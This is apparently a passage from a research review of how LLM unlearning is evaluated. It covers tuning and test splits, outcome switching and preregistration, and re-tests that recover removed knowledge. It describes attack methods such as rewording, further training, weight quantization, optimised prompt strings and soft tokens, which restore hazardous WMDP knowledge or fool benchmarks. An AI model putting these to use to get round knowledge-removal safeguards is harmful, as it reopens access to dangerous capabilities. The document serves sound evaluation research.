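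When a model must forget an exact text, the developer has the whole target and may use it for tuning, for choosing a checkpoint and for the final score. But a different prompt might still make the model produce the text, so the final test should include some prompts not used for tuning.

A fact is harder to test because people can ask for it in countless ways. *LACUNA* lists generalisation to unseen prompts, such as paraphrases, among the criteria for unlearning. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested how much the form of the question matters in text-only models. For each topic in their benchmark, SUITE, they chose 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question is how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect one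 refers only to "the disaster of January 1986".

The researchers used only direct questions to unlearn the facts from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a fact as still known if the model revealed it in response to any version of the question.

| Model | Known, direct questions | Known, direct or indirect | Known, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% |
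| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With RMU, 1 of 25 facts survived direct questioning, but 20 survived once indirect questions were included. The direct test questions were already rewordings of the training questions, so a paraphrase test would not have exposed this. RMU also beat NPO on direct questions but fell far behind it once indirect ones counted. Peleg and colleagues created both JensUn++ and the benchmark, so others need to confirm the method's lead, but the drop in RMU's performance does not depend on that lead.

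New questions are informative only if the original model could answer them. Khan and colleagues found that two of their three models had mostly memorised the exact questions. Before any unlearning, the original models scored 0.18 to 0.21 above the retain-only models on the forget set, but only 0.05 to 0.11 above when the answer options were reordered. Most of what an unlearning method could remove from these models was therefore tied to the original wording and layout.

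Nobody can list every fact in a whole domain, such as dangerous biology, let alone every question about it. WMDP keeps its test questions out of the unlearning data, but tuning on those questions weakens this safeguard. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) chose settings by weighing accuracy on MMLU against accuracy on the forget target. This is a sensible way to tune, but if the published scores come from the same questions, both will be somewhat optimistic. Splitting the questions at random would help only a little, because two questions about the same organism may test the same fact. Splitting them by subtopic would be safer.

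| What the researchers say is gone | Data for tuning | Data for choosing a checkpoint | Data for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact text | The text itself | The text itself | The text itself, with some new prompts |
| A fact, however anyone asks | The unlearning questions and a validation set of other wordings | The same validation set | New wordings, plus reverse and indirect questions |
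| A domain of knowledge | Questions on some subtopics | The same questions | Questions on other subtopics |

A claim that one method is better than another covers forget sets that nobody has tried yet, even when the target is an exact text. If users would tune the method again for every deletion request, tuning is part of the method, and the researchers may tune on each forget set they report. If they recommend fixed settings, they should test them on forget sets that did not influence the choice. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method on the Challenger disaster with one model, then applied the settings to three more topics and two more models. When they removed the four topics one after another with JensUn++, no facts survived from the first three, but 12% survived from the last. They had tuned only on the first topic, and the method removed the next two equally well, so there is little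 sign that the settings were overfitted to one topic.

### Choosing when to stop

Choosing a checkpoint is a form of tuning, and it matters a lot for methods that eventually wreck the model. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes three stages: rapid forgetting, a stable period in which the model recovers some retained knowledge, and collapse. It recommends stopping in the stable period, which researchers can identify from training plots. But if they judge the plots by eye, they may choose the checkpoint more carefully for their own method than for the baselines.

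The stopping rule can also guarantee the result. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) changes a few layers of the model, checks a forgetting criterion such as word-for-word memorisation, and adds another layer if the model fails. The process stops when the model passes, so a pass on the same passages is little evidence about whether the knowledge can be reached in other ways. This is fine for a claim about exact text, because a developer would want to continue until the text was gone.

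*ShadowBench* (2026) separates selection from scoring. It trained each method at five learning rates for up to three passes through the data, saving a checkpoint after each pass. It kept a checkpoint at which the model no longer gave the target's name when asked directly and had not collapsed, then used different probes to look for remaining knowledge. *H2DF* (2026) instead fixed a numerical rule in advance. Its method sets a target range for each forget example's score. For its short MUSE runs, it calculated the share $r_t$ of 200 validation examples that were still below their range at checkpoint $t$, and chose

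$$t^* = \arg\min_t |r_t - 0.5|.$$

*H2DF* calls this a practical heuristic and does not argue that one half is the best target. It matters more for risk of bias that the researchers set the rule before the full test, so they could not pick the checkpoint that would give the best published score.

Zhang and colleagues needed a retain-only model, which no developer would have, to find each method's peak forget quality on TOFU. Their plots therefore show what each method can reach if training stops at the ideal point, and a developer can expect somewhat less.

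### The retain side

Knowing the forget set does not justify tuning on the retain-side test data, because no developer can list everything else the model should still know.

Peleg and colleagues show that testing on the retain questions used in training can make unlearning appear to improve a model even when it lowers accuracy on new questions. After unlearning with NPO, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on the training questions but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about equally close topics. With GradDiff, it rose from 27.7% to 44.9% on the training questions and fell from 36.0% to 13.6% on the new ones. With RMU, which holds activations in place instead of training on the answers, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on either set. Testing on the training questions therefore favours methods that train on the retain answers.

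GEMMU's split only partly solves this problem. Its retain test uses new photographs and wordings, but they concern the same people and landmarks that the methods trained on, so the test may not detect damage to anything outside the retain set. SUITE also keeps five groups of more distant topics out of training. The Llama model's accuracy on those topics fell from 57.2% to 45.4% after NPO was used to remove all four forget topics, and to 54.6% after JensUn++ was used.

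*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) studies classifiers, but its tuning rule would work for language models too. It keeps the forget set fixed during tuning and estimates utility on validation examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set. *UnAct* (2026), which removes whole classes from a classifier, tests a way of choosing settings without a retrained model. It requires zero accuracy on the removed class and then maximises accuracy on the remaining classes. But it measures that second accuracy on the same test split it uses for its reported results, and it acknowledges that a practitioner would use a separate validation split. A reviewer could accept the tuning on the removed class and still mark down the reported accuracy on the remaining classes.

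### The same question in both sets

Splitting the data does not help if copies of a question end up on both sides of the split. MMBench, a multiple-choice test for models that take images, repeats each question with the answer options in a different order. Khan and colleagues found that its 4,377 labelled rows contain 1,175 unique questions, an average of about 3.7 copies of each.

Their experiment needed 100 forget questions and 900 retain questions. Suppose that a researcher draws these 1,000 rows at random, and that one forget question has four copies in the full data. Each of its other three copies has a chance of 900/4,376, or about 0.21, of landing in the retain set. The chance that at least one does is

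$$1 - (1 - 0.206)^3 \approx 0.50.$$

About half of the forget questions would therefore also appear in the retain set, so a method that uses both sets would train the model both to forget and to keep the same answers.

The retain-only model would be contaminated too, because its training data would include copies of half the forget-set questions. On clean data, LLaVA scored 0.99 on the MMBench forget set and its retain-only version scored 0.81. If training on a copy helped as much as training on the original row, the retain-only score would rise to about 0.90 and the difference would halve to 0.09, below the 0.15 that VGUA requires. Training on a reordered copy probably helps less, so the actual change would be smaller.

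Leaked test questions usually make a model look better than it is. In the retain set, however, they could make some unlearning methods look worse, because training on that set would restore answers that the method had just removed. The leak would also bias comparisons between methods, because plain gradient ascent never uses the retain set and so would not be affected.

Khan and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the question text, the options in sorted order, and a small greyscale version of the image. This catches reordered copies but not two differently worded questions about the same fact. Xu and colleagues say benchmark builders need to check for overlap between the forget and retain sets, and they list one benchmark, DUSK, that includes shared content on purpose. Overlap can be legitimate. If one newspaper's article must be removed but another's report of the same event stays,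 a model trained only on the retain set could still answer questions about the event, so the forgetting test should cover only what was unique to the first article.

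## Can outcome switching be detected when no plan was registered?

Outcome switching means replacing the planned main outcome with another after seeing the results. Keeping test data separate doesn't prevent it. Medical reviewers can often detect it because trial researchers are supposed to register a plan before they enrol patients. Unlearning researchers seldom publish a plan, so reviewers usually can't prove a switch and must rely on weaker evidence.

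### How medicine catches a switch

Registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep a dated public record of the outcomes researchers planned to measure. Suppose researchers registered pain at six months as their primary outcome, the main one for judging the treatment, but their paper leads with pain at six weeks. Anyone who compares the registry entry with the paper can see the change.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared planned outcomes with reported ones for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for a protocol dated before each trial began and used the registry entry if they found none. One researcher made the comparison, a second checked it, and a senior colleague reviewed it again, which took between one and seven hours per trial. If a paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly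 reported, because researchers can have good reasons to change a plan.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that the papers did not declare. The papers reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes as primary, and only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes appeared at all. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

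All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although the average paper reported several unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, but CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose the change.

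The 87% figure includes trials that left out a minor outcome as well as trials that replaced a primary one, so it doesn't mean 87% of the trials reached misleading conclusions. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles that made similar comparisons, nearly all in medicine. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Most of the articles didn't report whether the researchers had disclosed their changes, so these figures include both disclosed and undisclosed changes.

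### Results that never appear

Publishing only the best of several results can bias both the reviews that use the published result and the reviews that needed an unpublished one. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* (Page and Higgins, 2016) gives the example of a trial that measures blood sugar at three and six months and publishes only the three-month result because it looks better. A review that pools three-month results will include a number that the researchers picked for being favourable, while a review that pools six-month results will be missing a trial, making the remaining trials look too good as a group.

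The same could happen with unlearning scores. If a team measures both extraction strength and privacy but publishes only extraction strength, the published score is at risk of bias, and any summary of privacy results will be missing that team's result.

Page and Higgins examined how reviewers had applied the older Cochrane tool to 8,434 studies. Reviewers rated 13% of the studies at high risk of selective reporting. In 78% of those cases, the reason was a missing or incomplete outcome. Reviewers seldom cited selection among several measurements or analyses. This may reflect what reviewers can see more than what researchers do, because a hand-picked analysis is harder to notice than a missing outcome.

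Whole studies can also go unpublished, and a registry makes it possible to count them. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* started from 544 registered trials and found published results, in any form, for 382, leaving 162 with none. Unlearning research has no such registry. If a team tries a method on TOFU, finds that it performs worse than GradDiff and doesn't publish the result, nobody else can know that the experiment took place.

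### One set of models, two winners

OpenUnlearning shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Dorna and colleagues scored eight methods on TOFU for memorization, privacy and utility, each of which combines several metrics. They reversed the memorization score so that a higher value means that less knowledge remains. They then published two rankings of the same models. Their main ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three parts,

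$$H = \frac{3}{1/M + 1/P + 1/U},$$

and the one in their appendix leaves out privacy.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three parts (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.76 (2) |
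| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (recalculated) |

(UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own output, and AltPO trains it to give plausible alternative answers. The two Idk methods are the refusal baselines.)

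Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves GradDiff from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. GradDiff has the best memorization score in the table and no weak score apart from privacy, but its privacy score of 0.003 puts it last in the main ranking.

The appendix gives the retain-only model 0.58 in the ranking without privacy, exactly as in the main ranking. But its two remaining parts give

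$$\frac{2 \times 0.31 \times 0.99}{0.31 + 0.99} \approx 0.47,$$

so the printed figure was probably carried over by mistake. The correction matters because the retain-only model is what the methods are supposed to imitate. Four methods score above 0.58, but six score above 0.47. A score on which six of eight methods beat the ideal rewards them for forgetting too much. No method beats the retain-only model when privacy counts, which is a good reason to prefer the three-part ranking on TOFU. A safety team, which need not match that model, could still defend the other one.

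The type of average also affects the ranking. Dorna and colleagues say they follow the ranking procedure of SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning competition, but the competition used the arithmetic mean of its three component scores. With that mean, SimNPO would still rank first in the table, at 0.65, but GradDiff would move from last to second, at 0.59.

Memorization, privacy and utility can be used alone or combined, which gives seven possible outcomes. With harmonic means, SimNPO ranks first on four of them, GradDiff on two, and RMU on the one that combines memorization and privacy without utility. A researcher could therefore rank any of these three methods first among the eight by choosing the outcome, without training another model.

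Dorna and colleagues published both rankings and warned that the choice matters, so none of this is outcome switching. Chen and colleagues likewise advise readers of their multimodal comparison to look at the component scores alongside the combined one. A paper that gave only the favourable combination would be more dangerous, because its readers would have no sign that another existed.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers ordinary machine learning benchmarks less exposed to this problem than behavioural experiments on AI systems. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models' answers drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, and the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro considers benchmarks less exposed because their test sets and metrics are fixed. This applies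 only partly to unlearning, because researchers share test sets but have not agreed on the metrics or how to combine them.

### What can stand in for a registered plan

A benchmark's official metrics are the easiest substitute to check. TOFU came with forget quality and model utility, and MUSE with six criteria, so a paper that uses one of these benchmarks but leaves out an official score has departed from a public default. The researchers may have had a good reason, so the omission doesn't show that they computed the score and disliked it. Forget quality has known faults, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that membership inference is considered unsuitable for language models because it typically requires training many extra models. But that reason doesn't always apply, since the four membership inference attacks in OpenUnlearning need only a retain-only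 model and some unseen text for comparison. A reviewer should look for an explanation and judge whether it fits the experiment.

A paper that reports all the official metrics can still be selective by emphasising in its abstract the one on which its method won. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival, and each of four metrics is equally likely to favour either method, independently of the others. The new method would win on at least one metric with probability $1 - (1/2)^4$, or about 94%. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower.

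Shared tasks, in which organisers set a problem and score every team's entry, come closest to a registered trial. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), teams submitted code instead of finished models, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen. The organisers averaged scores for memorization, membership inference and MMLU. For the larger of two models, they excluded any entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, which was 75% of the original model's accuracy.

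The winner depended on that floor. A team called SHA256 scored 0.711 overall, ahead of the official winner, AILS-NTUA, which scored 0.706, but the organisers disqualified SHA256 because its MMLU accuracy was only 0.275. If they had set the floor after seeing the scores, SHA256 could reasonably have suspected them of choosing the winner. The floor also made up for a weakness of the arithmetic mean, which lets a high score in one part offset a low one in another. With a harmonic mean, SHA256 would have scored about 0.52 and AILS-NTUA about 0.65, so AILS-NTUA would have ranked higher even without a floor.

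Official scores also make it easier to check how teams later report their own results. The runner-up's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), gives the team's memorization score of 0.944, well above the winner's 0.827, but also its overall score of 0.487. The paper criticises the competition's metrics as insufficient, which may be right, though the team had scored only 0.048 on membership inference. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) likewise reports a 46% drop in MMLU alongside its memorization score of 0.964. If either team had reported only its memorization score, readers could still have found the other scores in the official results.

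The competition is also one of the few places where failures can be counted, because Ramakrishna and colleagues put the complete results online for more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. But fixed rules don't guarantee a good outcome measure. Most entries stayed above the MMLU floor, apparently because teams tuned their methods to stop before falling below it, and the winning model reportedly produced garbage for certain prompts. Each team could also submit up to five programs, of which only the best counted, so the winning scores are somewhat optimistic, although every team had the same allowance.

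Earlier versions of a preprint can reveal a change that the final paper does not mention. Preprint servers usually keep every version with its date. If the first abstract claims the best forget quality and the second claims the best extraction strength, the researchers changed their emphasis after they had results. The reason could be innocent, such as a peer reviewer's request for a better metric. An unchanged abstract does little to rule out switching, because researchers normally write even the first version after the experiments and could have switched outcomes before then.

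Released code can show which metrics a team was able to compute. OpenUnlearning stores the details of each experiment in configuration files, and a reviewer who finds a privacy test there but not in the paper can ask why it wasn't reported. But the file may contain only the framework's defaults, and a team can tidy its code before releasing it. The code may also never have run. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a software gate meant to enforce the project's preregistration, but discloses that none of the project's settings files activated it and that there is no evidence it ever ran.

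The rule for choosing settings may reveal more than the list of metrics. If a team tunes every method on one score and then ranks them on another, the first score shows what the team was aiming for, at least during tuning. The mismatch doesn't prove that the team switched outcomes, because it may have had a good reason for using different scores, as Dorna and colleagues did for leaving privacy out of tuning.

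When a team releases its checkpoints, anyone can compute a missing score on them and see whether the ranking changes. This shows whether switching outcomes would have mattered, which is more useful to know than whether the researchers switched. The check covers only the checkpoints the team chose to release, so it cannot uncover discarded runs.

How should a reviewer grade a paper that has no plan? *Trial registration and selective outcome reporting in 585 clinical trials* rated every trial without advance registration as having an unclear risk of selective reporting, not a high one. The same rule would give nearly every unlearning paper the same grade. To tell papers apart, an adapted tool needs questions that they answer differently:

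- Does the paper report the benchmark's official metrics, or explain why not?
- Does it give the parts of any combined score?
- Did someone other than the authors define the combined score before the experiment?
- Does the abstract's main claim hold on the other forgetting and utility scores in the paper?

A paper that claims overall superiority from a combined score of its own, without reporting the component scores, would deserve a high-risk grade even if nobody could prove that the outcome was switched. There is little room for selection when a paper reports all the official scores and bases its claim on all of them, whether or not it had a plan.

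### Would preregistration slow the field down?

Outcome switching would be much easier to detect if researchers preregistered their experiments, which means publishing a dated plan before running them. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed this for natural language processing in *Preregistering NLP research*. They also favoured registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before any results exist. Registered reports address unpublished studies as well as switching, because a negative result has the same chance of publication as a positive one.

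Machine learning researchers have tried both on a small scale. In 2020, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reviewed experimental protocols before there were results, and a successor workshop followed. But *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not currently require preregistration.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a short two-stage form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Researchers complete the first stage before training, fixing the question, data, metrics and baselines, and the second before they use the test set. To show why the metric should be fixed in the first stage, they give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be right nearly 100% of the time when predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because few posts do, but explain only about 35% of the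 variation when predicting the number of reposts. Hofman and colleagues also had machine learning researchers try the form on an example problem, and found that several might have produced biased estimates without it. This was a small interview study, so it is better evidence that the form is usable than of how much bias it prevents.

The main objection to preregistration is that much good research is exploratory. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents this objection in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One argues that many researchers start with a hunch about a model and can't know in advance which comparison will be interesting. The same philosopher adds that if preregistered papers gained prestige, supervisors would steer students towards safe, predictable questions, and that the reviewing would take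 time the field doesn't have. The other replies that exploratory work need not be preregistered, as long as its authors label it as exploratory.

That reply seems right for unlearning. Someone inventing a new loss function should be free to try fifty versions and look at every metric, but the later claim that the finished method beats existing ones needs a plan. Researchers can write that plan before they know the final settings. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a plan can specify the tuning procedure without the values it will produce. Vaccaro's template also includes a useful question about how much researchers tried before they registered.

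A harder problem is that researchers may already know the results when they register a plan. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic points out that few papers introduce new data, so a team could run its comparison on an old benchmark, see which method wins and then "preregister" it. Unlearning researchers can avoid this unusually easily by generating new data. Dorna and colleagues generated extra TOFU-style data with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the original, to provide unseen text for their privacy tests. A team could register its metrics, baselines and tuning ranges first, then generate new fictitious authors for the final comparison, so nobody could have seen the results in advance.

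COMPare found that undeclared changes were common even in trials with registered plans, so we shouldn't expect too much from registration. It exposes a change only if somebody compares the paper with the plan, and in medicine even leading journals often did not. But if a team registered a comparison on new authors and never published the result, other researchers would at least know that the team had planned one.

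## Do reported results hold up when other researchers test them?

When other researchers re-test well-known unlearning methods, the reported scores often hold up, but the claim that the knowledge is gone usually doesn't. Some of these re-tests are themselves flawed, because the test can put the missing knowledge back into the model.

### Small edits to the benchmarks

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, edited benchmark questions in ways that should not have mattered. On TOFU, they combined a question about a forgotten author and a question about a retained author in one prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right, as an unlearned model should.

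They then tried gradient ascent, a refusal method, and ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and garbles them before the model reads them. The refusal method and ECO did well on questions about retained authors when questions were asked one at a time, but much worse when they were asked in pairs, often because the model refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent's scores changed very little, though they were lower to begin with.

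In their WMDP experiments, Thaker and colleagues tested the claim that RMU preserves general knowledge. The reported MMLU accuracy was 58.1% before unlearning and 57.1% after. They replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning. The original Zephyr-7B model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because it had one fewer plausible option to reject, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28%.

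Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), from the same group, repeated this with a longer list of terms. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB each changed by less than one percentage point. The weakness therefore seems specific to methods like RMU, which scramble the model's activations on hazardous text. Their results on paired questions are harder to interpret. On questions about novels, gradient ascent's overlap with the original model's answers fell from 0.31 to 0.14 when the questions came in pairs. But they did not report this score for the original model, and answering two questions at once may lower any model's overlap.

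Thaker and colleagues also found methods that fitted the test questions themselves. ECO's classifier had learned from WMDP's questions and ignored the documents supplied for unlearning. The scoring software starts each question with a sentence naming the subject, and the harmless subjects often included the word "college". Without that sentence, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. (This applies to the first version of the ECO preprint.)

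A filter can still work on this benchmark. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half the questions and used it to filter the other half, which lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%. On TOFU, a simple search for the forgotten authors' names blocked at least 99.7% of forget-set questions and no others, which suggests that a system can score well on TOFU without unlearning anything.

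### Reworded questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent) on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They reworded the test questions, translated them, or added five answered questions on another subject before them. They report in their abstract that accuracy rose more than tenfold in some cases.

Accuracy in their tests is the product of two things:

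$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy on those answered}$$

They published the overall accuracy and the accuracy on answered questions, so the share answered can be calculated.

| Model and WMDP subject | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy when answering | Share answered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with LLMU, biology | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59% → 49% | 5% → 77% |
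| Llama with LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51% → 47% | 2% → 38% |
| Zephyr with RMU, biology | 14.6% → 27.4% | 39% → 35% | 37% → 78% |
| Zephyr with RMU, cybersecurity | 10.6% → 24.1% | 40% → 37% | 27% → 65% |

The scores rose tenfold because the model started answering again, and its answers were no more accurate than before. The largest rise, in cybersecurity, ended at 17.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. LLMU still left some knowledge in the model, which was right on about half the questions it answered. But the size of the rise depends on a very low starting point, which Doshi and Stickland partly created by choosing checkpoints of the models they trained that had accuracy below 20%. A model usually scores that far below chance only by failing to answer. They also left out one of LLMU's loss terms and acknowledge that including it might have improved the results.

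RMU did better. The Zephyr model in the table is the one that Li and colleagues released, and its highest biology score after rewording was 27.4%, still below the 31.2% they had reported. Doshi and Stickland's starting score was lower, probably because they counted a missing answer as wrong. No rewording recovered meaningful knowledge from Doshi and Stickland's Llama model with RMU.

A re-test from August 2026 supports one reported result but casts doubt on what it means. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on TOFU, all from the same starting model. NPO's inventors had claimed a forget quality above 0.05 when removing 10% of the authors, and Gupta and colleagues measured 0.942. SimNPO and AltPO also scored above 0.9 on all three forget sets. Two members of the re-test team apparently helped to invent AltPO, so the AltPO result isn't fully independent.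 Two methods that change only the prompt scored just 0.001 and 0.006 on the largest forget set.

Gupta and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the questions repeatedly to draw out the forgotten answers. By their measure, 73% to 84% of attempts succeeded against the four methods that change the weights, compared with 87.5% for an unprotected model. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model trained without any information about him could guess that from his name. They report no success rate for a model trained only on the retained data, so the share of lucky guesses is unknown. In a hand check of ten responses, the automatic judge was wrong about three, and two of those were wrong answers it had counted as leaks.

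Translated questions produced leaks in 2.95% of cases, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. These rates may be too low because the score measured word overlap. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic would have scored zero.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning of real knowledge from published papers. They wrote several kinds of question about each claim, divided them into two sets, and used only one set for unlearning. With GradDiff on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, exact answers about computer science fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning but only from 89% to 88% on the others. With NPO plus a retain term on Llama, forgetting did extend to the other questions. Accuracy on medical claims fell from 72% to 27% on the questions used for unlearning and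 from 56% to 15% on the others. But the MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so at least part of this forgetting may have been general damage to the model.

### Knowledge that returns after training or compression

Further training recovers more of the unlearned knowledge than rewording the questions does. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on general web text that they had not selected for biology. The released Zephyr model with RMU returned to 65.7% on WMDP biology, against 66.3% before unlearning. The Llama model with RMU, which had withstood every rewording, returned to 72.0%, slightly above the original 71.0%. General web text is unlikely to have taught the models thousands of specialist answers so quickly, so most of that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

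Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used text related to the forgotten subject but checked that it did not contain the answers. A language model rated written answers to WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method, on Zephyr-7B | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| GradDiff | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| KL Min | 2.19 | 6.14 |
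| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 |

Three of the five ended up above the original model's score of 5.92, so something besides recovered knowledge must have contributed, perhaps new background facts or a greater willingness to answer. With RMU, knowledge returned on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to complete sentences.

A small experiment with names suggests how retraining a model on text that omits the forgotten answers can restore them. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, made it forget the pair, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" returned in every test after enough retraining if the pair had originally appeared seven times in each list, but never returned if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had apparently made the model unlikely to produce either name without removing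 the association between them.

Compression can also undo unlearning. According to Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, earlier work found that storing a model's weights at low precision restores much of the forgotten knowledge, because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose that compression rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $\Delta$, and that unlearning moved the weight by a smaller amount $\delta$. The rounded value changes only if the weight crossed a boundary between grid points, which happens with probability of about

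$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}.$$

If unlearning typically changes a weight by 2% of the spacing between the values compression allows, about 98% of the weights round to the value they would have had without unlearning. Compression adds no facts, so knowledge that returns after compression is clearer evidence of incomplete unlearning than knowledge that returns after further training. Developers also often compress models anyway to save memory.

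### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that re-tests can teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. They took Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other, unrelated invented authors it had never seen. GPT-4 wrote all the profiles, so they probably share patterns that help a model to guess. Accuracy can therefore rise after further training on TOFU even when the model had no earlier knowledge of it to recover.

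Their second target is re-tests that use a computer-optimised string of text to draw out knowledge. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, such a string raised a model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP questions to nearly 55%. Each question has four options, so its answer carries two bits of information. Feng and colleagues compare the information in the correct answers with the amount that a string of 100 tokens can hold, given a vocabulary of 32,000:

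$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to contain the answers to the rest, even though it is long enough to hold them.

Feng and colleagues' own experiment is more worrying but still ambiguous. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers, optimised a string on it using seven questions, and gave that string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed answers to the original model, or it may have helped that model use what it already knew. Comparing it with a string optimised on a model without the answers would have distinguished these explanations.

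The answer format also affects measured accuracy. In their test of an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the option letters but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. So a re-test that uses only option letters may overstate how much a user could get from the model.

Feng and colleagues also describe a result that their argument does not explain well. Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set, and its WMDP biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The model can hardly have learned that much biology from five harmless examples.

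The clearest false positives come from audits with soft tokens, which are numbers fed into the network in place of words. The auditor starts with a chosen answer and adjusts the soft tokens until the model produces it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, counted how many soft tokens it took to get TOFU answers from Llama-2. A model trained on TOFU needed 2.95 on average, seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and a model that had never seen TOFU needed 3.07. The differences were not statistically significant, though the results varied so much that a small difference could have gone unnoticed. A further test leaves little doubt that soft tokens can make a model produce text it never learned. With ten of them, the researchers got a model to produce random strings more than 400 characters long, which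 it could not have learned.

### Which controls separate the two

A negative control is a case in which the test should find nothing. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the knowledge found in a re-test remained in the model after unlearning or was taught to the model by the re-test itself.

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Put a retain-only model through the same test | It gains as much as the unlearned model |
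| Keep the tested facts out of any further training | The gain disappears |
| Ask for answers that no model has learned | The test produces those too |
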